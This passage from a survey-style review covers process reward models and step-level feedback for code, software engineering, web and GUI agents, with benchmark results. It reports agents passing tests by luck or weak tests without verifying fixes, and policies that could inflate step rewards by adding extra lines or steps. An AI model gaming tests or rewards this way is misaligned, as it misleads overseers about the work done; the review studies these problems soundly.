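| Math-Shepherd PRM | 62.1 | 65.3 | 46.0 | 43.9 |

Code-Instrumented Reward did slightly better than the binary reward on reasoning and mathematics and slightly worse on code. Most of its lead in general reasoning came from one benchmark of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 48.5 and the binary reward scored 42.6. The comparison is promising but not decisive, because it covers only one model.

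The two mathematical PRMs did much worse than checking the answer. The one trained on PRM800K raised the three main averages by 0.6 to 1.2 points over the untrained model. The Math-Shepherd PRM lowered the mathematics average by 1.4 points, even though it was built for mathematics. Zhang, Liao and colleagues attribute this to the PRMs' narrow training, since the stories require long symbolic procedures quite unlike school or competition mathematics.

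Another, simpler reason may be that the reward in these runs was the lowest step score, so the model got no direct credit for a correct final answer. Dai's team, by contrast, gave line scores a small weight alongside the test results. The experiment shows that a mathematical PRM is a poor substitute for an answer check on these problems, but it doesn't show whether adding one to an answer check would help. Both the PRM rewards and Code-Instrumented Reward also give each response a single number, so GRPO still can't credit individual steps.

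### Rendering unfinished drawings

Some code produces a visible result long before it is finished. SVG and TikZ are languages for describing drawings as a series of commands, and a program that has drawn half a picture is often only a few closing tags or brackets away from being valid. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*, use this to train models that turn an image into code. In their method, IR4RL, a program adds the missing closing syntax after every drawing command, renders the partial picture and scores its similarity to the target. Each segment of code then gets credit for the change:

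*credit = similarity after the segment − similarity before it*

If the similarity rises from 0.40 to 0.65 when the model adds a roof, then drops to 0.55 when it adds a misplaced window, the roof gets +0.25 and the window gets −0.10. This resembles the progress measure of Setlur and colleagues, but it is based on the picture so far rather than the chance of eventual success, so it doesn't require sampling continuations. However, it can be short-sighted, because a background shape may lower the similarity until later shapes cover most of it.

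IR4RL deals with this by passing some of each credit back to earlier code, shrinking it by 10% for every token of distance. It also keeps the reward for the finished picture, because without it a model could receive only positive credits and still stop with half the drawing missing.

On a benchmark of illustrations, a 4-billion-parameter SVG model started with an image similarity score of 85.5 out of 100. Training with an outcome reward for the final picture raised the score to 92.9, training with segment credits raised it to 95.9, and combining the two raised it to 97.5. The combined method also cut the average program from 11,300 tokens to 2,500, and people preferred its pictures to those of the outcome-only model 74% of the time. For TikZ, the benefit of segment credits on their own was less clear. Partway through training, the scores were 81.1 with segment credits alone, 80.9 with the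 outcome reward alone, and 83.8 with both.

These are the largest gains from step feedback in any of the code studies here. Much of this is because, in this setting, nearly every prefix of a program can run, its output can be compared directly with the goal, and what the program has drawn generally stays drawn. Kaduri and colleagues say the method won't work for arbitrary code; half of a sorting program, for example, doesn't return a half-sorted list.

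### Whether execution can replace a trained PRM

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Reasoning Through Execution*, first released in December 2024, that running code gives good enough feedback that nobody needs to train a PRM for it. Their method, ORPS, involves no training. A model writes some reasoning and a complete program, runs the program on tests, then uses the results to criticise and score its own attempt. A search keeps the best attempts and prompts the model to improve them or try a different algorithm.

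The team tested ORPS with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on LBPP, which has 162 competitive programming problems. With a budget of 100 model calls per problem, ORPS solved 64.2%. Replacing the self-criticism with a trained PRM gave 35.8% when GPT-4o had written the PRM's training labels and 42.0% when people had checked them. Feedback on individual lines also gave a lower score (38.3%) than the feedback on whole attempts used in standard ORPS (59.9%).

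Both comparisons are weaker evidence against step-level feedback than they appear. The PRMs were trained on 13,644 labels in one case and 836 in the other, far fewer than PRM800K contains. The "lines" were lines of written reasoning, which the model scored before there was a program to run, while the whole-attempt version had access to test results. When Yu and colleagues removed execution from ORPS, its score fell from 59.9% to 43.8%, so most of the 21.6-point gap probably reflects access to execution rather than the size of the step.

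The later results support the first half of the ORPS argument. GPT-5.4 mini judged functions poorly when it couldn't run them, and the mathematical PRMs did worse than a plain answer check. The second half has held up less well, because small steps seem to be a problem mainly when they can't be checked. Adding function labels to whole-program feedback helped somewhat, and IR4RL worked best when it rendered after every command and got steadily worse as it rendered less often.

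Trained PRMs are still useful when no tests are available. FunPRM chooses between finished programs without running them, which is partly why the paper leaves ORPS-style methods out of its comparison. None of these studies compares a well-trained code PRM with ORPS using the same tests and the same compute.

### What running code cannot establish

A passed test shows only that the code gave the expected result on that input. In one of Nechnech's examples, a program has to decide whether a pile of shoes forms matching pairs, and the model's function uses the wrong rule. It still got a positive label because the only surviving test used an empty pile. Such cases seem fairly uncommon. When the team made small deliberate changes to the reference functions, the tests caught 92.6% of nearly 28,000 altered versions. But real mistakes can be subtler than a flipped comparison sign, and 17% of testable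 functions had no valid test.

The tests can also be too strict. Because the expected answers come from the reference function, a function fails if it handles an empty list in a different but sensible way, even if the program never passes it one. Weak tests hurt ORPS more visibly. On LBPP, the same Qwen model solved 59.9% of problems using its own tests and 77.8% using the benchmark's, although the second figure may overstate the method's performance if those tests also decided the final score.

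Functions that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. One may return a distance in metres, for example, while the next expects kilometres. Step-KTODER largely avoids this problem by fixing the names, inputs and descriptions of the functions in advance, so the stronger model has already done the design work. Even so, when the team tested functions inside the model's own program instead of the reference program, about one label in ten changed. Replacing every function known to be bad still left a quarter of the failed programs broken. Whole-program tests are therefore still necessary, especially in a large repository, where an agent's edits must fit code it didn't write.

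Running code also reveals little about a good design that doesn't run yet. A program with the right algorithm and a missing bracket fails every test. The need for runnable pieces affects which problems get into the training data. Step-KTODER dropped TACO's hardest categories and kept only 19% of the remaining medium problems after splitting them into functions. In FunPRM's layout, the first step is a main function that calls helpers the model hasn't written yet. A programmer can often see at that point whether the plan is sound, but there is nothing to run, so any feedback has to come from a person or a model that reads the code.

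## Judging the steps of software engineering agents

A function can be tested only if someone has specified its correct behaviour, but a software engineering agent often starts with only a bug report and a repository, which holds all of a project's code. Each action the agent takes, such as searching or editing a file, is one step. Its trajectory consists of these steps and what it observes after each one.

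Take a bug in Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, where the faulty code calls `method.upper()`. A sensible trajectory might look like this:

1. Search the repository for `method.upper`.
2. Read the code around it.
3. Edit the faulty line.
4. Write a test that would have caught the bug.
5. Run the tests for that part of the library.
6. Review the changes and submit them.

Only step 3 changes what the library does, so running the project's tests after step 1 or 2 gives the same result as before, whether the agent opened the right file or the wrong one. Even an edit can be hard to test alone, because a fix may need changes in three files and the tests keep failing until the last change is made.

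Rollout labelling is hardly practical either. In *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a run with the larger model took about 70 steps and 22 minutes. Sampling eight continuations from every step would mean 560 partial runs, or about 100 hours of running time for one bug. Most projects therefore rely on a model that reads the trajectory.

Studies of software engineering agents usually report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests that people have checked. The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, and the programmer Simon Willison counted 231 from Django alone. Scores have risen quickly. In an older comparison that Willison reported, the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, solved 76.8%. By June 2026, according to R&D World (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 88.6%, Claude Fable 5 95.0% and Claude Mythos 5 95.5%. The experiments below mostly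 use smaller open models with much lower scores, so they are useful for comparing kinds of feedback but don't show what the best agents can do.

### Giving advice during a run

*When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-PRM, in which a strong model reads the agent's trajectory while the agent is working. The model checks for inefficient behaviour from a fixed list, such as redundant exploration, loops of tool calls or failure to stop, and advises the agent on how to correct it.

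Nanda, Khan and colleagues (*Wink*, 2026) tried a similar approach on the coding agents that engineers at Meta use. They drew up a list of problems by studying hundreds of trajectories that users had disliked. Classifiers then found at least one of these problems in 29% of about 43,000 trajectories. The most common were ignoring instructions (16%) and repeatedly failing to call a tool correctly (14%).

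Wink's observer reads the trajectory at fixed intervals, every five steps in one experiment. It runs alongside the agent, so the agent doesn't have to wait. If the observer finds a problem, it names the type of problem and inserts advice into the agent's context. For an agent that kept rereading an unchanged file, the advice was to stop and use the copy already in its history.

Agents recovered in 91% of the conversations with one intervention and 79% of those with several, where "recovered" means that a judge model detected progress and no repeat of the problem in the next 15 steps. A recovered agent may still have failed the task. The figures also have no control group, and some agents had already resolved the problem before the advice arrived.

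A 15-day randomised trial gives better evidence. With Wink switched on, agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session and engineers had to step in 4.2% less often. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. The effects are small, partly because the trial included many sessions that needed no advice, and Nanda and colleagues don't report whether agents completed more tasks. In a sample they sorted by hand, 39% of recoveries were escapes from loops and 26% followed a reminder of the original task with an updated plan. When agents failed to recover, the most common reason was that they ignored the advice.

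An agent may understand a problem and still fail to fix it. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*, using the task of getting a project to run on a new machine. They took working setup instructions from 323 repositories and had language models plant errors in them, such as a wrong file path or an unsupported version of Python. Because they knew every error, they could check separately whether an agent explained the error, proposed a correct fix and ended up with a working installation.

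Repo2Run, an agent built for this job, did best with Claude 4 Sonnet. It explained 52.2% of the errors correctly and proposed a correct fix for 47.3%, but produced a working installation only 22.9% of the time. With the same model, the general coding agent OpenHands scored 54.2%, 36.1% and 10.6%. Part of the drop occurs because many sets of instructions contain several errors, and one missed error can make the installation fail. These models are also well over a year old. Still, the results suggest that a correct diagnosis from an observer would often not be enough.

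### Scoring a run against a rubric

SWE-TRACE, from the phone maker vivo, turns judgments about an agent's work into a number. For each bug, a language model writes a rubric of weighted criteria. These cover which files and functions the agent should find, what kind of change it should make, whether it avoids pointless repetition and how many steps it should need.

*rubric score = sum of (criterion weight × how well the trajectory meets the criterion)*

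To produce this score, the team trained a PRM on pairs of trajectories for the same bug. In some pairs, one trajectory passed the tests and the other failed. In the rest, both were plausible, and a judge model used the rubric to pick the better one.

The paper's abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, but during reinforcement learning the PRM scores only the finished trajectory. The reward combines this score *s*, between 0 and 1, with the test result:

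*reward if the tests fail = (1 − γ) × s*

*reward if the tests pass = γ + (1 − γ) × s*

Because the constant γ lies between 0.5 and 1, a run that passes always earns more than one that fails. If γ were 0.7, a tidy run that failed with a rubric score of 0.9 would earn 0.27, while a messy run that passed with a score of 0.1 would earn 0.73. ReCode, described earlier, rewarded good reasoning only when the program passed. SWE-TRACE also ranks the failures, so GRPO can still learn when every attempt at a bug fails.

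The PRM does score steps when the trained agent runs. The policy proposes several next actions, the PRM scores the trajectory so far with each action added, and the agent carries out the action with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

| Training or selection method | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating successful runs | 33.6 | 56.4 |
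| Imitating shortened runs | 37.8 | 59.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning with tests only | 36.2 | 61.1 |
| Or reinforcement learning with tests and rubric | 38.9 | 63.5 |
| The rubric-trained model, choosing among full runs | 40.2 | 69.9 |
| The rubric-trained model, with the PRM choosing actions | 40.7 | 71.2 |

Adding the rubric to the tests raised scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points, or about a dozen tasks, and cut token use by roughly 10%. Training on tests alone lowered the small model's score. Choosing actions with the PRM raised the larger model's score by another 7.7 points, compared with 6.4 from sampling several full runs. The main advantage of choosing actions was speed, at 37 minutes per task instead of 64.

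The shortened runs in the second row come closest to ordinary process supervision. At each step of these runs, an automatic checker used the relevant tests and the location of the correct repair to pick the best of several candidate actions. This helped slightly more than the rubric did. The information the checker used was available only because the team had planted the bugs itself.

### One score for the whole run

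Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, don't judge steps at all. They trained an ORM to read a whole trajectory and predict whether the agent had solved the task, with a yes or no. The score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

*score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))*

SWE-RM doesn't run tests, although its training labels came from them. Using its score to choose among 32 runs raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max. In reinforcement learning, adding its score to the test result gave 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone.

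That gain is about as large as the gain from SWE-TRACE's rubric, though the two experiments differ too much to compare directly. In both, the extra reward was a single number for a finished run, so neither result is evidence that crediting individual steps helps.

Shum and colleagues also found that a reward model can be good at choosing runs but bad as a training reward. Two of their early reward models improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but training was smooth with the first and collapsed with the second. The second was worse at separating successful runs from failed ones, and its calibration error was about three times as large. (If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the runs it scores at 0.9 succeed.) Selection only requires a good run to get the highest score, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score. This is a reason to be cautious about any agent PRM tested only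 on selecting runs.

### Predicting the result of an unfinished run

Waiting for a run to finish can waste time and compute, especially if the agent went wrong early. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, therefore predict the final test result from a partial trajectory. They distinguish this from a PRM, which they define as scoring a single action. Like Math-Shepherd, they estimate how likely a partial attempt is to succeed, but they have a judge model read the attempt instead of sampling continuations.

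Contextual Early Reward (CER) starts with several partial runs on the same task. A judge compares them and writes a rubric for that task and stage, drawing on lessons from earlier tasks where it ranked runs badly. It then scores every candidate on this rubric and must cite evidence from the trajectory. The search continues the best candidates and drops any that score lower than the run they extend. CER needs to rank the candidates correctly, but its probabilities don't have to be accurate.

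The table shows results with eight candidates per task. Tokens are in millions per task and include the cost of judging.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra, solved (%) | Tokens | Qwen 3.6 27B, solved (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6 | 3.2 | 64.5 | 0.6 |
| SWE-RM, finished runs | 61.6 | 25.7 | 67.6 | 5.3 |
| Best rubric judge, finished runs | 63.4 | 26.0 | 69.4 | 5.4 |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8 | 4.0 | 68.6 | 1.9 |
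| CER, 60 steps | 67.6 | 9.1 | 71.4 | 5.0 |
| Perfect choice among finished runs | 76.2 | – | 78.6 | – |

The judge that reads less does better partly because CER also searches, putting more effort into promising runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of its judgments. Another reason is that agents rarely abandon a wrong first idea about the cause of a bug, so many failures are visible early. SWE-RM gained only about three points over random choice in this comparison, and Yao and colleagues suggest that it transfers poorly to models and agent setups unlike those in its training data.

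In the reinforcement learning experiments, each run stopped after 40 steps and the rubric score was the whole reward. Qwen 3.5 9B rose from 44.5% to 51.6%, compared with 49.7% after training on full runs and test results. Training with the rubrics also used 53% fewer tokens, but that figure excludes the work of preparing them, which a stronger model had done using earlier runs with known test results. The 1.9-point lead is small, and the reported margins of error don't cover variation between training runs.

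The rubric and the tests agreed on which of two runs was better only 60.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It's surprising that such a noisy reward worked at all. It may have worked partly because it was available more often than a useful test result. In 34% of the groups of runs, every run got the same test result, so the tests gave nothing to learn from, while the judge left only 10% of the groups unranked.

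### Passing tests by luck

An agent can also do poor work and still pass, which *AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls a lucky pass. The agent reaches a passing patch (its set of code changes) by going in circles, retrying blindly, skipping verification or taking steps out of order.

To find lucky passes, they compare each run with other successful runs on the same task. They first use a set of rules to label every step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. They then merge five passing runs, never including the one being scored, into a graph. Runs that begin alike share a path, which branches where their approaches differ. Two steps count as the same if they search for the same thing with different tools, or read overlapping parts of a file. Each complete path is one known way to solve the task. They score a new run out of 100, based mainly on how much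 of the best-matching path it covers and how orderly its work is.

Of 1,136 passing runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, 122 were lucky passes, or 10.7%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Five passing runs on the Requests bug show how much the scores can vary:

| Model | Steps | Score | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11 | 88 | Fixed the line, added a test, ran the tests and reviewed the changes |
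| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 | 67 | Fixed the bug after more searching than necessary |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 33 | Edited the code and stopped without testing it |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 32 | Wrote a script to reproduce the bug, with no edit to the library |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 22 | Searched and read repeatedly, with no edit to the library |

The last two rows are strange, because a run that changes nothing can't fix a bug. Either the logs are missing an edit or the tests passed for some other reason, so these rows are poor examples of a correct fix reached by a bad process.

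The 10.7% figure also depends on the team's cutoff score of 47. When they rebuilt the graphs from a different selection of runs, the rate was 8.3%. They classed 41 of the lucky passes as incomplete fixes that passed because the tests were weak. But they classified them automatically, based on low overlap with the graph, which doesn't prove that the patch was missing anything.

For finished code, there is firmer evidence that passing tests isn't the same as good work. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports a basic score for each model and a "tasteful" score that also takes account of design. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score, at 56.8%, but its tasteful score was only 15.9%. Claude Fable 5 had a basic score of 46.5% and a tasteful score of 29.1%.

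### Unusual routes to a good fix

A score based on reference runs penalizes an agent that solves a task in a way none of those runs did. This happened in 15 of the 122 lucky passes. In one, on the documentation tool Sphinx, the agent reproduced the bug, fixed it and checked the fix, but scored 37 because it covered only 11% of the reference. Excluding all 15 lowers the rate of lucky passes to 9.4%.

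Judging runs only by their overlap with the reference graph would be much worse, because about 53% of passing runs were orderly but had little in common with it. AgentLens also gives credit for orderly work, so most of these runs counted as solid rather than lucky. They still seldom reached the top tier, and training on the score would therefore probably push agents towards the usual routes. Seven of the eight models also scored lower, by up to 3.8 points, when Sahoo and colleagues built the graphs without any runs from the model they were scoring.

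Some apparent bad habits are poor predictors of success. Blind retries appeared in 46.0% of passing runs and 44.9% of failing ones. Redundant steps were more than twice as common in the best passing runs as in the lucky ones, probably because the best runs were longer and more thorough. Loops waste time on any route, which is a reason to penalise bad habits, as Wink does. But a penalty for every repeated step would also penalise some of the most careful work.

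The harm from an unfair score depends on how the score is used. In SWE-TRACE's training, an unusual fix that passes still gets a higher reward than any failure. The risk is greater while the agent is working, because the rubric specifies which files should matter and the PRM can reject an unexpected action before the agent tries it. This is probably less of a problem for CER, because its judge sees the candidate runs before writing the rubric and the search keeps several of them. SWE-TRACE doesn't report how often its PRM rejects an action that would have led to a correct fix. Measuring this would require running the rejected branches to the end, which is the computation the method is meant to avoid.

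## Checklists as step rewards for web agents

A web agent carries out tasks in a browser. At each step it receives the current page, as a screenshot or a text outline of its links, buttons and boxes, and chooses an action such as clicking, typing or scrolling. Web pages don't come with unit tests, and a single click rarely shows whether the agent is making progress. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae et al., 2025) therefore breaks each task into a checklist of subgoals and trains a PRM to judge how far an action advances them.

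Web agents arguably need step scores more than mathematics models do. A mathematics model can write eight solutions to a problem and submit the best one, but an agent that tries eight times to book a flight may buy eight tickets.

### Demonstrations, checklists and rejected actions

The training data starts with human demonstrations. Annotators wrote tasks, such as making a reservation or looking up information, for 50 websites and recorded themselves completing them. Reviewers discarded 15% of the data, which left 851 tasks. Easy tasks typically took about 5 steps and hard ones about 20.

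GPT-4o then used each task's instruction and demonstration to write a checklist. The checklists usually have three to five items and are deliberately coarse. For example, if the demonstrator applied two filters, the checklist has one item for filtering, so an agent can apply the filters in either order.

The demonstrator's action at each step serves as the good example. For the bad ones, the team had several models propose actions for the same page and kept up to five that differed from the demonstrator's. A different action can still be valid, as typing "Sony Camera" straight into a search box works just as well as clicking on the box first. The team used rules to filter out such actions, mostly by comparing the type of action and the element it acted on.

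The paper's abstract reports 40,000 preference pairs, but its appendix lists 9,473 demonstrated actions and 30,960 rejected ones. Those add up to about 40,000 actions, so the number of pairs is probably closer to 31,000.

### Scoring an action

Web-Shepherd first writes a checklist for the task. For each proposed action, it then writes some feedback and answers "Yes", "In Progress" or "No" for every item. The reward uses the probabilities of the first two answers:

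*reward = average over all items of (probability of "Yes" + 0.5 × probability of "In Progress")*

Suppose a web agent's task is to add the cheapest headphones rated at least four stars to the basket. The agent has searched for headphones and is considering clicking the four-star filter.

| Checklist item | "Yes" | "In Progress" | Item score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for headphones | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
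| Filter by rating | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Sort by price | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Add the cheapest to the basket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The item scores add up to 1.5, so the reward is 1.5 ÷ 4 = 0.375. For a click on an advert, the filter item might score only 0.05, and the reward would fall to about 0.26, so the agent would click on the filter instead.

Both actions start from the same page, so the gap between their rewards reflects the difference in their progress on the checklist. The reward doesn't measure promise, the chance of eventually succeeding. An agent could complete three of the four items and then find the headphones are out of stock.

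### Tests on recorded steps and live tasks

Kim and colleagues also built WebRewardBench, which tests PRMs without running an agent. At each of its 776 steps, the PRM has to score the demonstrated action above four rejected ones. Trajectory accuracy is the share of tasks in which it does this at every step. Some of the tasks come from WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as an online shop and a forum. On the WebArena tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd had a trajectory accuracy of 85.0%, compared with 15.0% for GPT-4o as a judge.

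However, the WebArena part has only 69 steps. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 20 tasks, so 85.0% would be 17 of them. Web-Shepherd also had reference checklists for this test. On the larger part, drawn from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks, it scored 51.3% to 61.2% with reference checklists and 38.5% to 50.0% with its own.

Checklists helped untrained judges too. GPT-4o picked the demonstrated action in 53.6% of WebArena steps with a checklist and 37.7% without one. Adding a screenshot to the text outline cancelled the gain.

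The team then ran live agents on WebArena-Lite, a subset of 165 tasks. At each step the agent proposed five actions and carried out the one with the highest score. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

| Agent | No guidance | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Web-Shepherd 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.64 | 24.24 | 34.55 |
| GPT-4o | 31.52 | 26.67 | 39.39 |

With Web-Shepherd's guidance, GPT-4o-mini completed 18 more tasks, enough to put it ahead of GPT-4o working alone, and GPT-4o completed 13 more. Web-Shepherd also cost about a tenth as much to run as the GPT-4o-mini judge. With that judge, GPT-4o completed eight fewer tasks, so choosing among more actions doesn't help if the judge chooses badly. But on tasks that used GitLab, a site for managing code, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 56.25% to 46.88% with Web-Shepherd's guidance.

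### Useful scrolling and imaginary filters

In a review of 30 successful and 30 failed runs, the team found that Web-Shepherd sometimes gave a low score to scrolling that would have revealed information the agent needed. Checklists are prone to this error because scrolling rarely completes a subgoal, and the PRM has to score each scroll before its result is available. Web-Shepherd also failed to account for the effects of earlier actions, which led agents to repeat them.

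Some checklists included features that the website didn't have, such as a filter. This does little harm if every possible action scores 0 on that item, because the ranking stays the same. But if the PRM gives partial credit for looking for the filter, opening an irrelevant menu could score higher than sorting by price.

The rejected actions have a similar problem, because some of them may be valid. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their rules can't catch every valid alternative, and they checked the rejected actions by hand only for the benchmark. Each valid action wrongly labeled as rejected trains the PRM to prefer the demonstrator's route over another that works.

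They also didn't use the reward to train an agent, because of the compute required. The reward measures how much of the checklist is complete, so an agent that received it at every step could increase its total reward by taking extra steps, just as Dai's policy did by writing extra lines. Rewarding only the change in the score, as IR4RL does for drawings, would avoid this.

### Comparing actions without a checklist

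*WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) drops the checklist. Its PRM compares two possible actions at a time. It writes a few principles that suit the task and the current page, applies them to both actions and picks the better one. To choose among five candidates, it runs a knockout tournament.

WebArbiter uses the same training data as Web-Shepherd. It first learned to imitate example judgements that OpenAI's o3 wrote for 10,000 of the pairs. Reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs then rewarded it for naming the right action.

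Zhang and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, WebPRMBench, with 1,150 steps from four sources, including AssistantBench, which has research tasks on the open web, and WorkArena, which has tasks in business software. The table shows the percentage of steps on which each judge preferred the correct action to all four alternatives.

| Judge | Mind2Web | WebArena | AssistantBench | WorkArena | Average |
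|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5 | 68.7 | 70.0 | 70.2 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7 | 43.9 | 30.0 | 25.5 | 43.3 |

Both trained PRMs did best on Mind2Web, whose websites supplied their training data. Web-Shepherd did badly elsewhere, and on WorkArena it was barely better than picking one of the five actions at random. WebArbiter's principles seem to help with unfamiliar sites. A version that learned to give reasons without stating principles scored 94.3% on Mind2Web but only 41.5% on WebArena.

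Web-Shepherd's 43.9% on the WebArena part of WebPRMBench is hard to reconcile with its result on WebRewardBench, where it chose correctly at 95.7% of the WebArena steps. The two benchmarks use different steps and different wrong actions, and the correct actions in WebPRMBench come from successful agents instead of human demonstrators. Each team's PRM also did best on that team's own benchmark, which is a reason to be cautious about both benchmarks.

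WebArbiter also did well at guiding live agents. Averaged over the five WebArena-Lite sites, GPT-4o completed 47.0% of tasks with WebArbiter's guidance, 40.7% with Web-Shepherd's and 31.9% alone. The Web-Shepherd figure comes from the earlier paper, and WebArbiter's percentages are consistent with about 155 tasks rather than 165. If ten tasks were missing, WebArbiter would still lead after counting them all as failures. Web-Shepherd's checklists compared best with WebArbiter on the content management site, where tasks follow standard patterns. The two PRMs tied there when guiding GPT-4o, and Web-Shepherd was slightly ahead when guiding GPT-4o-mini.

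In this second set of runs, GPT-4o's average rose slightly, to 33.0%, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so the harm that Kim and colleagues found may not be consistent. GPT-4o-mini was better than Web-Shepherd at judging recorded WebArena steps but much worse at guiding agents on live tasks, so accuracy on recorded steps is evidently a poor predictor of how much a PRM will help an agent.

Scores on the full WebArena are higher. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, December 2025) reported 54.6% with GPT-4o. Its agent also scores possible actions with a reward model, but it can return to an earlier page to try another route, and it puts off actions that can't be undone. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so agents using late-2026 models probably do considerably better.

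### Step labels for training agents

This kind of guidance helps only while the PRM is running. Training can improve the agent itself, and several teams have tried it, mostly with agents that work from screenshots of phone or desktop apps.

In *GUI-Shepherd*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) had people label 52,000 actions as positive or negative, with no neutral label for harmless exploration. Half of the actions came from AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks in Android apps. The team trained a PRM on the labels and used it to train an agent with PPO. The agent received the PRM's score after every action, plus a small reward for correct formatting, but no extra reward for finishing the task.

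In a check of 100 labels, human labels were 98% accurate and GPT-4o's were at best 92%. When the team used the PRM to choose actions for an untrained agent, the success rate was 36.2% with human labels and 34.4% with GPT-4o's, a difference of two tasks. On another benchmark, which tests single actions, the PRM was hardly better than letting the agent rank its own suggestions, choosing the right type of action 81.1% of the time compared with 80.8%.

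*TGPO* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gets step labels by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. Suppose two attempts both click the button that sorts products by price, but only one succeeds. If every step gets the label of its whole attempt, the same click is labeled both right and wrong. The team found such conflicts in 38.7% of cases in their data for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on live websites.

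They dealt with this by merging matching pages from all the attempts into a tree, much as AgentLens merges successful runs into a graph. The tree shows how far each page is from the goal, which gives a measure of progress:

*subgoal reward = length of the shortest route ÷ (steps taken so far + fewest steps still needed)*

If the shortest route has six steps, and an agent has taken four and needs four more, the reward is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. The agent loses a point for going in a loop. It gains a point when an action has the expected effect, and another when the action's format is valid. The routes in the tree come from real attempts, so they can't include a filter that doesn't exist. But the method can measure the distance to the goal only if some attempt has reached the goal.

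### Using evidence from the whole run

Two projects from 2026 score actions only after the run ends, when the judge can see what each action led to. Both teams criticise milestones set in advance, because an agent may reach the goal by a route that misses them. They also criticise judging an action from a fixed number of neighbouring screens, because the relevant evidence may appear much earlier or later.

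*StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tracks the items a task involves, such as a contact's name or a file. The idea comes from network security, where engineers mark traffic to trace its source. A vision model lists the items and looks for them on every screen. Each item has a "stain" between 0 and 1. While the item is visible, its stain equals the model's confidence that it is there, and the stain usually halves with each step the item is out of sight. A stain of 0.8 would fall to 0.4 and then 0.2.

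High or changing stains point to steps that may matter. A judge model then checks each of these steps using all the screens that involve the same items. On phones and desktops, these screens were usually spread over more than ten steps. The final reward weights stains at 40% and confirmed progress at 60%. Stains alone made a poor reward because an agent can have the right item on the screen without doing anything useful with it. Failed runs still averaged 0.62 on stains alone.

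In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a judge divides the run into groups of consecutive actions that share a subgoal. The judge labels whether each action worked and how much it contributed to the subgoal, and a fixed table converts the labels into a score. Each group gets a score in the same way for its contribution to the task.

*reward for an action = action score × group score*

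An efficient, useful action scores 0.8. If it belongs to a merely exploratory group, which scores 0.4, its reward is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Scrolling should fare better here than with Web-Shepherd, because the judge can assess whether the agent used what it found. The judge still makes many mistakes. On a benchmark with a human label for every step, it found 57.2% of the wrong steps, but only 30.6% of the steps it marked as wrong were wrong.

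The grouping also relies on the agent's description of what it is doing, which may be misleading. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with ExeVRM, a reward model that takes as input only the instruction and a video with one frame per step. Like an ORM, it predicts whether the whole run succeeded, but it also locates where a failed run first went wrong. To get more examples of failure, the team took recordings of successful runs and had GPT-5.2 write plausible instructions that didn't match them, marking the step where the mismatch became clear. ExeVRM classified 84.7% of runs correctly, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2.

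### Results for trained agents

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by agents trained with outcome feedback and by agents trained with step feedback. StainFlow and Adaptive-Group add step rewards to the outcome reward.

| Method | Test | Before training | Outcome feedback | Step feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Shepherd | AndroidWorld | 32.8 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| TGPO's tree labels | Online-Mind2Web | 26.8 | 27.1 | 34.4 |
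| StainFlow | AndroidWorld | 48.3 | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Adaptive-Group | Three OSWorld desktop apps | 22.6 | 30.4 | 34.5 |

The TGPO row compares KTO trained on whole-run labels to KTO trained on labels from the tree, the paper's cleanest test of step labels. The full method starts with imitation learning, then uses DPO with more weight on the most important choices. It reached 38.4%, compared with 34.0% for ordinary DPO on pairs from the same tree.

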